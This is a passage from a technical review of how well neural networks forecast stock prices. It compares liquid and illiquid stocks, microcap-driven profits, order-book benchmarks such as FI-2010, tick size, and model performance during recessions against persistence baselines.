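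The paper also has no persistence forecast. When daily price changes are independent, the variance of the price over a test of T days averages about T/6 times the variance of a single day's change. Persistence therefore typically scores about

price-level R² of persistence = 1 − 6/T

Yaqoob and Abdullah say their data cover several years but give no dates. With five years of data, the test would last about 250 days and persistence would typically score 0.98, higher than the LSTM on all nine stocks. With only two years, persistence would score 0.94, higher than the LSTM on eight. The network may therefore have had no skill on the "good" stocks either.

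Low liquidity alone is unlikely to have lowered Gillette's score to 0.72. Days without trades leave the average squared error of persistence unchanged. Bid–ask bounce does add error, but in a 250-day test of a stock whose fair value moves by 2% a day, the spread would have to be about 10% of the price before persistence scored as low as 0.72. Gillette's price may also have moved outside the range of the network's training data, which would hurt a forecast of price levels however often the shares traded.

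Other details make the scores hard to rely on. Yaqoob and Abdullah kept the parameters with the lowest "validation loss" over 25 passes through the data, but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they measured that loss on the test set, the scores are too high. The text refers to ten stocks, but the results list nine, and one chart shows Fatima Fertilizer, which is not among them. The introduction mentions backtests of simple trading strategies, but the paper doesn't report their results. Yaqoob and Abdullah also write that a stock's daily high and low prices must mathematically be negatively correlated, although the two normally rise and fall together.

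The study shows only that this LSTM's price forecasts scored lower on two stocks than on seven others in one test period.

A model can have a high R² on a liquid stock and still forecast less accurately than persistence. In the case report *A Search-Then-Forecast Transformer Framework for Mid-Term Stock Price Prediction*, Liu (2026) forecast the price of Luoyang Molybdenum, a large and actively traded Chinese company, over the next 20 trading days. Measured against the average price in the input window, every combination of model and window length had an R² between 0.91 and 0.97. The largest transformer, with a 120-day window, had an R² of 0.91, but its average absolute error was 17.5% above that of persistence, and its forecasts had a slightly negative correlation with the actual prices. The test had at most 88 overlapping forecasts, equivalent to about five separate 20-day periods, and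 Liu trained each network from only one random starting point, so the ranking of the models could easily change with another stock or year.

### A test that would separate the explanations

A better test would need hundreds of stocks, because differences between individual stocks would be mostly noise. With 1,000 test days for one stock, the correlation between forecasts and returns has a standard error of about 0.03, roughly as large as the correlation a good daily model achieves.

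Researchers could sort stocks by liquidity before the test period, using zero-return days, Amihud's ratio and the bid–ask spread separately. They would then forecast returns and compare each network with a persistence forecast on the same days. They would also need to guard against out-of-date prices and bid–ask bounce, for example by using quote midpoints. Because illiquid stocks also tend to be volatile, researchers would need to compare liquid and illiquid stocks with the same volatility. If accuracy still differed, liquidity would be a credible cause. Pakistan would suit this test because Bekaert and colleagues' count of zero-return days there suggests that many of its shares trade rarely.

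To test the oil explanation, researchers could estimate each stock's exposure to oil from the training years, then compare the network's errors on days with large oil price moves to its errors on equally volatile days without them. If the explanation is right, errors should increase more for exposed stocks. Adding earlier oil prices to the inputs would then show whether the missing information could have helped a forecaster or arrived too late.

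### Where the profits come from in the United States

The best evidence for US stocks comes from *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2019; final version 2023). Its main model, an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers, forecast each stock's return over the next month from company characteristics. In each month of the test, from 1987 to 2017, the portfolio bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest.

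They then removed stocks that are hard to trade or sell short. One test excluded microcaps, the smallest listed companies, which made up 64% of the sample by number in 1987 and 39% in 2017. Another kept only companies with a credit rating from Standard & Poor's. The strictest test also dropped each rated company from a year before any downgrade to a year after it, to remove companies in financial distress.

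The monthly returns below come from the *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions* and are before trading costs. A value-weighted portfolio holds stocks in proportion to company size, so microcaps affect its return less. The adjusted returns exclude what the portfolio earned from its exposure to six well-known sources of return, including the market, company size and momentum.

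| Stocks included | Equal-weighted | Equal-weighted, adjusted | Value-weighted | Value-weighted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47% | 2.24% | 1.58% | 0.99% |
| Without microcaps | 1.24% | 0.35% | 1.04% | 0.35% |
| With a credit rating | 1.37% | 0.65% | 1.06% | 0.51% |
| With a rating and no downgrade within a year | 0.67% | −0.03% | 0.79% | 0.30% |

Removing microcaps cut the return by a third to a half and the adjusted return by 65% to 84%. The value-weighted adjusted return fell to 0.35% and was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. CUHK Business School's *The Limitations of Using Artificial Intelligence to Pick Stocks*, which covers an earlier version of the paper, gives reductions of 62% without microcaps, 68% without unrated companies and 80% without distressed ones. By any of these measures, a large part of the profit came from stocks that many investors could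 not trade in large amounts.

The last row relies on hindsight, because nobody knows a year in advance which companies will lose their rating. Shares of such companies tend to fall, so selling them short on a network's forecasts earns money. Dropping them raised the average monthly return of the stocks sold short from 0.06% to 1.10% in the equal-weighted portfolio. The row therefore shows how much of the profit came from companies heading into trouble. An investor who wanted to avoid distressed companies could have removed only those already downgraded, and might have kept more of the profit.

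Part of the drop may also come from training the network on microcaps. When Avramov and colleagues excluded microcaps from both training and testing, the equal-weighted return was 1.51%, compared with 1.24% when they excluded them only from testing. The difference is about a fifth of the lost return. The network apparently learned patterns from the smallest companies that fit larger ones less well.

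Ordinary linear regression, like neural networks, did worse without microcaps. Its equal-weighted return fell 61%, from 1.22% a month to 0.47%. Machine learning and traditional methods lost similar proportions under the restrictions, according to the summary of the paper in Advisor Perspectives' *The Promise of Machine Learning* (2023). But instrumented principal component analysis depended much less on microcaps. This method explains returns by a few common factors and lets each stock's exposure to them vary with its characteristics. Its value-weighted return was 1.11% a month on all stocks and 1.09% without microcaps.

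Profits also depended on market conditions. After months in which the VIX was above its median, the network's adjusted return was 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points a month higher than after calmer months. Low market liquidity also had a positive estimated effect, but most of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Turbulence evidently did not stop this network from ranking stocks. The wider spread of returns in turbulent months may explain the higher profit, and may also explain why 2008 was the LSTM's best year, although trading usually costs more in such months.

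Not every study finds that profits depend so heavily on small stocks. Bai and Pukthuanthong (2021) used classifiers to predict which US stocks would outperform others, and report that their results held among large companies. Even so, their Sharpe ratio was 3.35 when they weighted the selected stocks equally and 1.67 when they weighted them by company size.

### What remains after costs

Avramov and colleagues conclude that trading costs reduce performance further because the strategies replace many holdings each month and take extreme positions. Cheng told CUHK Business School that an average investor "would struggle to achieve alpha after taking transaction costs into account", where alpha means a return beyond compensation for risk. Cheng added that some traders could still profit from the strategies.

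Suppose the portfolio replaces half of the stocks it has bought and half of those it has sold short each month. For every $1 invested on each side, it then trades $2 worth of shares a month. Without microcaps, costs of about 0.17% per trade would wipe out the adjusted return of 0.35%. The equal-weighted portfolio of all stocks would break even at about 1.1% per trade, but it holds many microcaps, for which half the bid–ask spread alone can exceed that.

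Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov reported the opposite result in a 2023 paper on the expected returns of machine-learning strategies. According to LeCompte, they tested nine models on up to 320 published predictors, adding each predictor only after its publication so that the models could not use a pattern before investors could have read about it. The portfolios were value-weighted. According to the abstract, quoted in Quantpedia's *The Expected Returns of Machine-Learning Strategies*, an LSTM earned an adjusted return of 1.20% a month after costs, with a t-statistic of 3.46, despite replacing more than half of its holdings. Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov argue that the difficulty of trading the chosen stocks does not explain the result.

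The two papers use different predictors, networks and cost estimates, so comparing them does not show why their results disagree. An LSTM may find useful information in the history of each characteristic that an ordinary network misses. The 1.20% may also depend on the assumed costs, which are hardest to estimate for the least liquid stocks. Running both networks on the same large companies with the same costs would show which explanation is right.

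Trading costs matter even more for daily forecasts, which require more frequent trading. In the backtest by Rahimikia and colleagues, most of the profit before costs came from small companies. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues argue in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier* that most papers on machine learning ignore trading costs and so imply unrealistic profits from illiquid stocks. One remedy is to include these costs in the loss that the model minimises during training. Training then tends to favour patterns that last for months and also hold for large companies.

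### Small companies in China

The contrast by company size is clearest in China. Leippold, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Machine learning in the Chinese stock market*, forecast monthly returns on more than 3,900 stocks using 1,160 inputs that combined company characteristics with economic data. They retrained the models every year and tested them from 2012 to 2020. The table shows the average return R² of five neural networks, measured against a forecast of zero. The US figures, which Leippold and colleagues took from work by Gu, Kelly and Xiu, compare the 1,000 smallest companies with the 1,000 largest.

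| Return R² | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| China, one month ahead (smallest 30% and the rest) | 4.85% | 0.57% |
| United States, one month ahead | 0.44% | 0.62% |
| China, one year ahead (smallest 30% and the rest) | 5.77% | 6.18% |
| United States, one year ahead | 4.37% | 4.30% |

At a one-month horizon, the networks forecast small Chinese stocks far better than large ones. Leippold and colleagues attribute this to individual investors, who dominate trading in China, often speculate over short periods and prefer small stocks. As evidence, they show that companies whose shareholders own small stakes on average were also easier to forecast, with an R² of 3.13% compared with 1.88% for the others.

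A small company is not necessarily a thinly traded one, however. The value of shares traded in China in 2019 was 224% of the market's total value, about twice the US rate. Leippold and colleagues sorted companies by size, so their comparison does not show how well the networks predict stocks that rarely trade. Liquidity measures, such as the number of days without trades and the variability of trading volume, were still the models' most important group of inputs.

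The one-year results appear to reverse the pattern, but they are weak evidence because the R² values are inconsistent. Small and large companies together make up the whole sample, so the R² for all stocks should lie between the values for the two groups. For four of the five networks, it is lower than both. Leippold and colleagues may have used different observations for the groups than for the full sample, but they do not mention this.

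They also built value-weighted portfolios with and without the smallest 30% of companies. Their benchmark network, which has four hidden layers, produced these results before costs:

| | All stocks | Without the smallest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly return from buying the top tenth | 4.50% | 2.60% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.68 | 1.20 |
| Monthly return from also selling short the bottom tenth | 5.40% | 3.53% |
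| Sharpe ratio | 2.91 | 2.55 |
| Monthly return from holding all stocks equally | 1.56% | 1.10% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The portfolio with short sales is mostly hypothetical because, in July 2020, investors could sell short only about 800 of more than 4,000 Chinese stocks. Buying the top tenth was feasible, and it still earned more than twice as much as holding every stock equally, even without the smallest companies.

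Leippold and colleagues estimate that buying and later selling a stock normally costs about 0.25%. Even at 0.80%, the highest cost they tested, buying the top tenth of all stocks earned 3.92% a month, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.46. They did not repeat this test for the portfolio without small companies, but if it replaced its holdings at the same rate, a 0.80% cost would cut its monthly return from 2.60% to about 2.0%.

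To measure how far prices move while an investor is trading, they compared the opening price with the average price over the next half hour. Those recorded prices do not include the effect of the investor's own orders, which would be largest in small companies. The cost estimates therefore suit a modest portfolio better than a large fund.

Part of a portfolio's measured return can come from trades that investors could not have made, as China's daily price limits show. Most Chinese stocks could rise or fall by no more than 10% in a day, and hardly anyone would sell once a price reached the upper limit. Leippold and colleagues repeated the test without buying stocks that had closed at the upper limit, and delayed sales of those at the lower limit. These changes affected only about 0.7% of stocks, but they reduced the equal-weighted portfolio's monthly return from 4.91% to 4.59%, a relative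 drop of about 6.5%.

### Other emerging markets

*Stock returns forecast* (2018) describes a neural network that also predicted intraday returns better for smaller companies, this time in Brazil. Its trading rule earned between −5% and 11.2% of what a perfect forecaster would have made, and trading costs could substantially reduce the true profit, according to the paper.

A more recent test covers emerging markets as a group. *Exploring the Synergy of Quantitative Factors and Newsflow Representations* (2025) compares forecasts from company characteristics with forecasts that a language model makes from news:

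| | Company characteristics | News |
|---|---|---|
| Average percentage error (lower is better) | 1.461 | 1.194 |
| Correlation of forecasts with returns | 0.049 | −0.015 |
| Annual return from buying the top stocks and selling short the bottom | 42.2% | −9.7% |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.96 | −1.57 |

The news forecasts had the smaller average error, but they tended slightly to rank better-performing stocks below worse ones, so trading on them lost money. Like the US figures for all stocks, the 42% return combines large and small companies, so one cannot tell how much of it an investor could have earned.

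### Why the measures disagree

An illiquid stock can be harder to forecast at the price level than a liquid one, yet have more predictable recorded returns and still be less profitable to trade. The invented example below compares two stocks over the same test period. For the illiquid stock, the model can predict only bid–ask bounce, which it does from the previous day's return. The typical forecast is one standard deviation from zero.

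| | Liquid stock | Illiquid stock |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of daily returns | 1.5% | 4% |
| Standard deviation of the price over the test | 15% | 8% |
| Bid–ask spread | 0.03% | 3% |
| Price-level R² of persistence | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Return R² of the model | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Gain on a typical forecast at recorded prices | 0.05% | 0.56% |
| Gain after paying the spread | 0.02% | −2.44% |

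The liquid stock would do better than the illiquid one on Yaqoob and Abdullah's measure but worse on return R². Only the last row matters to a trader. The illiquid stock's low price-level score also has little to do with liquidity itself. Persistence would have scored 0.93 if that stock's price had ranged as widely as the liquid stock's.

Bid-ask bounce cannot explain most of the profit in the monthly studies, because a month's return is large compared with the spread of all but the least liquid stocks. Some of the predictability in these studies is probably real and persists because trading on it is expensive. A trader who expects a microcap to gain 1% will leave it alone if buying and selling the shares costs 2%. The price then stays wrong, and a network can keep finding the same pattern for decades.

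Return R² also understates how much more profitable forecasts are on paper for small stocks than for large ones. In the US figures above, the networks had a slightly lower monthly R² for small companies than for large ones (0.44% compared with 0.62%), yet excluding microcaps removed much of the profit in Avramov and colleagues' test. Both can be true because small stocks move more. If monthly returns have a standard deviation of 20% for small companies and 9% for large ones, the predictable parts have standard deviations of 1.3% and 0.7%, so the small companies offer nearly twice the gain before costs.

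Whether an investor can collect that gain depends on the stock's trading volume at the time, which may be easier to forecast than the return. In *Trading Volume Alpha*, Goyenko, Kelly and colleagues (2025) predict each stock's volume and convert the prediction into an expected trading cost. They then weigh that cost against the loss from holding a portfolio that differs from the intended one. Training the model directly on this trade-off worked better out of sample than training it to predict volume with a standard loss function.

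## Tests on order-book data

Out-of-date prices and bid–ask bounce make the effects of liquidity hard to see in daily data, but exchanges record every order. These records show what a stock would cost to trade at each moment and how many shares are on offer. Neural networks trained on these records usually forecast the next few seconds, and researchers have tested the networks almost entirely on liquid stocks.

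### What an order book contains

An order book is an exchange's list of orders that are waiting to trade. A limit order names a price and waits until someone accepts it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once at the best price available. If the highest waiting bid is $40.00 and the lowest waiting offer is $40.02, then

mid-price = (40.00 + 40.02)/2 = $40.01

Most order-book studies forecast the mid-price, which avoids bid–ask bounce and is less likely than a closing price to be out of date. The data are also plentiful. *Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting* (Briola, Bartolucci and Aste, 2024) had about 890,000 test observations a day for Apple alone. But neighbouring observations overlap heavily, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

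The tick size is the smallest price step an exchange allows, which was one cent for all the US stocks discussed here. Briola and colleagues call a stock large-tick if its average spread is at most about 1.5 ticks, and small-tick if it is at least about 3. In 2017 Bank of America traded near $25 with a spread of 1.1 cents, or about one tick, while Alphabet traded near $934 with a spread of 44 cents, or 44 ticks. Despite this difference in ticks, small orders cost about the same in both stocks, because the spread was 0.044% of the price for Bank of America and 0.047% for Alphabet.

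Large-tick stocks tend to have long queues of orders at the best quotes, and the queues contain information about the next price move:

queue imbalance = (shares at best bid − shares at best offer) / (shares at best bid + shares at best offer)

With 900 shares at the bid and 100 at the offer, the imbalance is 0.8. Buying 100 shares would use up the offers and raise the mid-price. In *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, Gould and Bonart (2015) used the imbalance as the only input to a logistic regression that forecast the direction of the next mid-price move for ten liquid Nasdaq stocks. The regression's forecasts were better than those of a model that ignored the queues, by about 50% to 60% for large-tick stocks and 10% to 30% for small-tick stocks.

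This kind of signal stops being useful when the queues change, often within seconds. A daily return combines thousands of small moves with the effects of news that arrives during the day or overnight. A network that forecasts the next tick well may therefore be unable to forecast the next day's close.

### Published models on new stocks

The standard test for these networks has long been FI-2010, a public dataset that Ntakaris, Magris and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark Dataset for Mid-Price Forecasting of Limit Order Book Data*, built from five Helsinki stocks over ten trading days in June 2010. The task is to classify the coming change in the mid-price as up, down or stable. One class may be much more common than the others, so researchers usually report the F1 score instead of accuracy. For the "up" class,

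precision = correct "up" forecasts / all "up" forecasts

recall = correct "up" forecasts / all actual rises

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a network forecasts 80 rises, 60 of them correctly, and 100 rises occur, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%. The macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. Random guessing scores about 33% when the classes are equally common.

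In *LOB-Based Deep Learning Models for Stock Price Trend Prediction* (2023), Prata, Masi and colleagues reran 15 published networks with their LOBCAST software. They first repeated the FI-2010 test, then built similar datasets from six Nasdaq stocks for ten days in July 2021 and ten in February 2022, when the crisis in Ukraine had made markets more volatile. The table gives average F1 scores over several horizons for five of the networks.

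| | Published score | FI-2010, rerun | July 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BINCTABL (attention network) | 80.1% | 82.6% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| DeepLOB (convolutions and an LSTM) | 78.9% | 71.4% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| TransLOB (transformer) | 87.3% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 50.4% |
| ATNBoF (attention network) | 67.1% | 40.9% | 53.1% | 48.0% |
| MLP (plain network) | 51.8% | 48.0% | 55.5% | 53.1% |

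TransLOB had the highest published score but scored 28 points lower when rerun on the same data, so a change in the market cannot explain the drop. The original result may have been wrong, or the rerun may have missed a setting that mattered. When Prata and colleagues searched for good settings, about half of their training runs scored an F1 of 33% or less, which shows how sensitive these networks are to their settings.

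BINCTABL's results replicated, and it was the best network on FI-2010, but it scored lower on the new stocks. Prata and colleagues report an average drop of about 19.6%, which appears to mean percentage points below the published scores. In July 2021, its score was 21.4 points below the one from their own rerun.

Prata and colleagues trained and tuned every network afresh on the new data, so outdated parameters cannot explain this loss. They suggest that it arose because Nasdaq is a more efficient market than Helsinki and because researchers had fitted their designs too closely to one small dataset. FI-2010 is also an odd benchmark, because BINCTABL's score on it rose from 81% one step ahead to 92% ten steps ahead, while forecasts normally get worse further ahead. Prata and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from the labels, which average more future prices at longer horizons and so contain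 less noise.

According to their abstract, all the models did significantly worse on new data, but five of the 15 scored higher in July 2021 than in the FI-2010 rerun. The main change was a narrower range of scores, from 41–83% on FI-2010 to 53–61% in July 2021. The average score fell by only about two points in the more volatile month, from 57.6% to 55.8%, though ten days are a small sample of turbulent trading.

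These tests don't show how well the networks predict thinly traded stocks. Ntakaris and colleagues left out illiquid stocks because they needed enough data for training. They note that most of the roughly 23,000 active order books in their source were very illiquid, with sparse, noisy data. Prata and colleagues chose from the more liquid half of Nasdaq. *DeepLOB* (2018) also used liquid stocks, to keep trading costs small, and describes such stocks as generally harder to predict than less liquid ones.

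Researchers still use FI-2010. *The Inference-Compute Frontier for Limit Order Book Prediction* (Hedges, 2026) quotes macro-F1 scores of 82% to 93% on it for two networks from *TLOB* (Berti and Kasneci, 2025). Hedges's own network improved on the best of these scores by 0.5 points at one horizon and 0.25 at another. These gains are far smaller than the 20 or so points that a good design can lose on other stocks.

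### Tick size and accuracy

In a 2025 journal paper, Briola and colleagues examined which stocks suit forecasting with a neural network. They trained the network DeepLOB separately on 15 large Nasdaq companies in each year from 2017 to 2019, using 45 days for training and about the next 10 trading days for testing. The network forecast whether the mid-price would rise or fall by at least one tick over the next 10, 50 or 100 order-book updates.

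They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random forecasts and 1 for perfect ones. The averages below come from their results for individual stocks, which cover the first half of the test data. The last three rows give a stricter measure, the share of complete transactions that the network got right.

| | 10 updates | 50 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, small-tick stocks | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
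| Correlation, medium-tick stocks | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Correlation, large-tick stocks | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Correct transactions, small-tick stocks | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Correct transactions, medium-tick stocks | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Correct transactions, large-tick stocks | 10% | 15% | 15% |

At 100 updates ahead, forecasts for small-tick stocks were no better than chance, while those for large-tick stocks still contained a clear signal. Gould and Bonart also found large-tick stocks more predictable using a one-variable regression, so the difference is unlikely to be specific to DeepLOB. Briola and colleagues attribute it to the structure of the order book. Large-tick stocks have long queues at adjacent prices, while the books of small-tick stocks have gaps, so the fifth-best offer may be 5 cents from the best one in one snapshot and 30 cents away in the next.

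The choice of target probably exaggerates the difference. One cent was 0.04% of Bank of America's price in 2017 but 0.001% of Alphabet's. For Alphabet, the network therefore had to forecast moves that were tiny compared with the spread and may have been mostly noise. A target proportional to each stock's spread or volatility would make the comparison fairer.

Tick size can also cause a regime shift. Suppose a $500 stock has a spread of 10 cents, and the company splits each share into ten. The new shares trade at $50, and the same percentage spread is now one cent, the smallest allowed. Although the business has not changed, a small-tick stock has become a large-tick stock overnight, with longer queues and a different relation between the order book and the next price move.

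### Why accurate forecasts often cannot be traded

To measure usefulness, Briola and colleagues turned each series of forecasts into trades. A forecast of "up" opens a purchase, "stable" keeps it open, and "down" closes it and opens a short sale. They did the same with the actual price moves and counted how many transactions matched:

share correct = matching transactions / (actual transactions + forecast transactions − matching transactions)

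If the actual moves produce 10 transactions, the forecasts produce 12, and 4 match, the share is 4/18, or 22%.

The timing of errors matters more here than their number. A network that wrongly forecasts "stable" in the middle of a rise does no harm, because the position stays open, but one wrong "down" forecast closes it too early. For small-tick stocks, the network misclassified 29% of rises over 10 updates as falls and 27% of falls as rises. For large-tick stocks, most of its errors were forecasts of "stable".

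Acting only on confident forecasts reduced the share of correct transactions. For Pfizer, at a horizon of 50 updates, the F1 score was 57% and 15% of transactions were correct. When Briola and colleagues kept only forecasts with a probability of at least 90%, the F1 score rose to 79%, but the share of correct transactions fell to zero. A transaction needs both an entry and an exit, and the filter often removes one of them.

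The measure has its own limits. It gives no credit for a transaction that starts slightly late but would still have made money, and it ignores trading costs. The costs alone can rule out a profit. Pfizer's average spread in 2017 was 1.11 cents. A trader who buys at the selling quote, correctly expects the mid-price to rise by one cent, and then sells at the buying quote makes

1.00 − 1.11 = −0.11 cents per share

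before fees. For Alphabet, the same correct forecast of a one-cent rise would lose about 43 cents. Traders can avoid paying the spread by placing limit orders, but those may not trade before the price moves away. Speed is another obstacle, because for Pfizer 50 updates took less than a second in 38% of cases and less than ten seconds in 86%.

Prata and colleagues' trading simulation gives little reason for optimism either. It covered three days in July 2021 and ignored trading costs. The strategy, which bought one share at a time, was profitable only for Netflix and Landstar System, whose prices were rising. Because it never sold short, its results depended heavily on whether each stock rose or fell.

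### Apple and Bank of America, from half a second to a minute

In *Event History Over Scale* (October 2026), Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues compared networks on 2024 data for Apple and Bank of America shares. They built two very small transformers, with 7,203 and 14,371 parameters, that read the last 128 individual orders, cancellations and trades. The rival networks, some with more than a million parameters, read snapshots of the order book. One of the small transformers had the highest macro-F1 in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 1.7 points.

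The forecast horizon affected the scores far more than the choice of network did. In the table, one step is ten order-book updates, and the scores are the highest that any network achieved. The text below explains the last two columns, which are not from the paper.

| Steps ahead | Average time (Apple) | Average time (Bank of America) | Best F1 (Apple) | Best F1 (Bank of America) | Share of change already known | F1 from the known part alone |
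|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 66.7% | 73.5% | 43% | 55% |
| 20 | 0.9 seconds | 10 seconds | 53.7% | 59.2% | 17% | 46% |
| 50 | 2.3 seconds | 25 seconds | 44.5% | 45.5% | 6% | 40% |
| 100 | 4.5 seconds | 50 seconds | 40.0% | 39.3% | 3% | 38% |

Schaurecker and colleagues smoothed the target to reduce noise. They compared the average of the last ten mid-prices with the average of ten mid-prices ending at the horizon. Suppose the price has just jumped by two cents and then stays where it is. The past average is still below the current price, so the label can be "up" even though nothing happened after the forecast. If successive price changes are independent, the part of the target that is known in advance is

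known share of variance = 2.85 / (steps ahead − 3.3)

A forecaster who assumes only that the mid-price will not change can use this known part. If the changes are normally distributed and the forecaster predicts "up", "flat" and "down" about as often as they occur, the last column gives the macro-F1. This method is a form of persistence forecast. Schaurecker and colleagues instead compared their networks with a constant forecast of "flat", which scores only 19% for Apple and 22% for Bank of America at ten steps.

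Real mid-prices move in half-cent steps and often don't change, so the last column is only a rough guide. But it suggests that the networks have a real advantage at the shortest horizon and hardly any at 100 steps. DeepLOB's results also show how much the target matters. Its F1 for Apple stock 100 updates ahead was 32% in Briola and colleagues' test, which used unsmoothed prices, and 64% in this one. The years and training procedures also differ, so smoothing may not account for the whole gap.

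The comparison only weakly supports Briola and colleagues on tick size. Bank of America's spread was one tick in 91% of snapshots, against 33% for Apple, and Bank of America's scores were higher at the first three horizons but slightly lower at the fourth. The two stocks trade on different exchanges, and the Apple test lasted one day. Schaurecker and colleagues say that they cannot tell from two such stocks whether the spread explains why individual orders helped more for Apple than for Bank of America. They also warn that nobody could have obtained these exact scores in live use, because they set the threshold for "up" and "down" using the whole test period.

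The tests included one thinly traded market, for European electricity, where the typical spread was about 60 ticks. The small transformers' advantage there was 3.8 points at ten steps, larger than for either stock. But electricity contracts differ from shares in so many ways that this result is weak evidence about thinly traded companies.

### Evidence that the relations are stable

The most important counterevidence comes from Sirignano and Cont (2019), in *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*. They trained a network on billions of quotes and trades in US stocks and found a relation between past orders and the direction of price moves that held across stocks. The network's out-of-sample accuracy was stable over time, and it also worked on stocks outside the training data. According to *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022), the experiment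 used 500 stocks for training and another 500 for testing.

According to the 2018 version of *Universal features of price formation in financial markets*, the network trained on all stocks was more accurate than networks trained on any one stock. The study is a much stronger test of transfer than LOBCAST because it applied the same trained parameters to new companies. It also used far more data than LOBCAST, for which Prata and colleagues trained on six days per stock. They acknowledge that longer histories might have improved their results. In one of their experiments, nearly all the networks did better on SoFi Technologies after training on all six stocks than after training on SoFi alone.

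In the same 2018 version, Sirignano and Cont report that dividing the training data into large-tick and small-tick stocks did not help. This need not contradict Briola and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A long queue of buyers may push up the price of every stock, so that one rule fits them all, but the effect may be strong in Bank of America and barely detectable in Alphabet. A network given the quotes can also infer a stock's spread and adjust its forecast. Pooling stocks can therefore be the best way to train even if accuracy varies widely between them.

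Stability over time is harder to judge. Berti and Kasneci write that existing networks fail to generalise across market conditions, and report that stock prices have become less predictable. Sirignano and Cont posted the first version of their paper in March 2018, so a decline in predictability since then would not contradict their finding. A relation can also keep its form but weaken as more traders act on the same queues and leave less to predict.

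Part of a measured decline could come from setting the forecast horizon in order-book updates, as most of these studies do, instead of in seconds. If updates arrive twice as fast as they did ten years ago, a forecast 100 updates ahead covers half as many seconds, and the typical price move within it may be smaller. A fixed threshold would then label more moves "stable", which changes the F1 score even if the market is as predictable as before.

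Researchers could test whether an older network is out of date or prices have become less predictable by comparing the network with a newly trained one on the same days, with the forecast horizon set in seconds.

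## Forecasts during crises and commodity shocks

As in the earlier comparison of calm and harder periods, forecast errors rise in a crisis when prices move further, even if the forecasts are as good as before. Larger errors therefore don't by themselves show that neural forecasts fail when markets change. A crisis has made a model worse only if the model's errors rise relative to those of a simple forecast over the same days.

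Suppose a network has learned only to copy today's price, and does so imprecisely, missing it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.29%. In squared percentage points,

squared error = variance of returns + 1.67

| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Error of persistence | 1.00% | 3.00% |
| Error of the network | 1.63% | 3.27% |
| Network's error divided by persistence's | 1.63 | 1.09 |
| Return R² | −167% | −19% |
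| Gap in squared error | 1.67 | 1.67 |

When a network's error doubles during a crisis and the error of a persistence forecast, which assumes that the price will not change, triples, the ratio of the first error to the second falls. This can happen without any improvement in the network, because its unchanged imprecision is smaller relative to the larger returns. A falling ratio is evidence of skill only if it drops below 1.

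*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found that the rankings did change in forecasts of annual GDP growth between 2020 and 2022. Errors rose for every model and doubled in some cases, but Chronos and Moirai held up best, while persistence, which repeats the last figure, fell to the bottom. A lockdown quarter lowers that year's growth rate and then lifts the next year's, which is measured from a lower base. Persistence misses both the fall and the rebound. Stock returns have no such built-in rebound, so this result is weak evidence of how the same models would do on stocks.

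The pandemic had little effect on how volatility forecasting models compared with each other. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) compares foundation models with Log-HAR, a linear regression on recent volatility, for 50 assets before and after the COVID-19 shock. The models that did worse than Log-HAR over the whole sample also did worse in both periods, with one exception at the monthly horizon before March 2020.

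### Seven recessions

*Stock Price Predictability and the Business Cycle via Machine Learning* (Wang, Fu and Fan, 2023), an older study of the S&P 500, has the longest record of crises, covering the seven US recessions from 1973–75 to 2020. Wang, Fu and Fan tested an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM (which reads the input window in both directions) and a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM). For each recession, they trained the networks on earlier data and tested them on equal amounts of recession and expansion data.

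For their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues trained 42 networks, 21 of them without any recession data. Of those 21, 15 had a larger squared error in the recession than in the expansion. The six exceptions were all the networks tested on two recessions, which they place in the late 1970s. Their sub-periods end in 1980 and 1983, so these must be the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82. The market was about as volatile in those recessions as in the adjacent expansions. Wang and colleagues credit effective monetary policy, but the similar volatility is enough to explain the exceptions, whatever caused it.

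They also calculated a return R² against the historical average, which for daily returns is close to a forecast of zero. These are the results for the GRU, usually the most accurate of the three designs:

| Recession | Squared error (scaled prices) | Return R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | 0.029 | −103% |
| 1980 | 0.027 | −98% |
| 1981–82 | 0.012 | −233% |
| 1990–91 | 0.034 | −135% |
| 2001 | 0.115 | −120% |
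| 2007–09 | 0.035 | −38% |
| 2020 | 0.611 | −57% |

The GRU's error was largest in 2020 and smallest in 1981–82, but its R² was second best in 2020 and worst in 1981–82. This matches the invented example, in which large returns hide a network's imprecision. Every recession R² in the paper is negative, ranging from −17% to −1,604%, so no network beat the simple forecast in any recession. The evidence that recessions made the networks worse relative to the simple forecast is much weaker, since only 13 of the 21 had a lower R² in the recession than in the expansion.

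Wang and colleagues estimate the fee that an investor would pay for the forecasts, using the mean and variance of the returns that each network forecast rather than the returns that an investor would have earned. The fee is higher in recessions for 16 of the 21 networks, and they suggest that such models become more valuable in volatile periods. But a network that lags behind a crash keeps forecasting a price well above the latest one, which the formula counts as a high return. The LSTM's gain on this measure in 2020 was 0.068, or almost 7% a day, while its R² was −289%.

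### Why recession data helped only half the time

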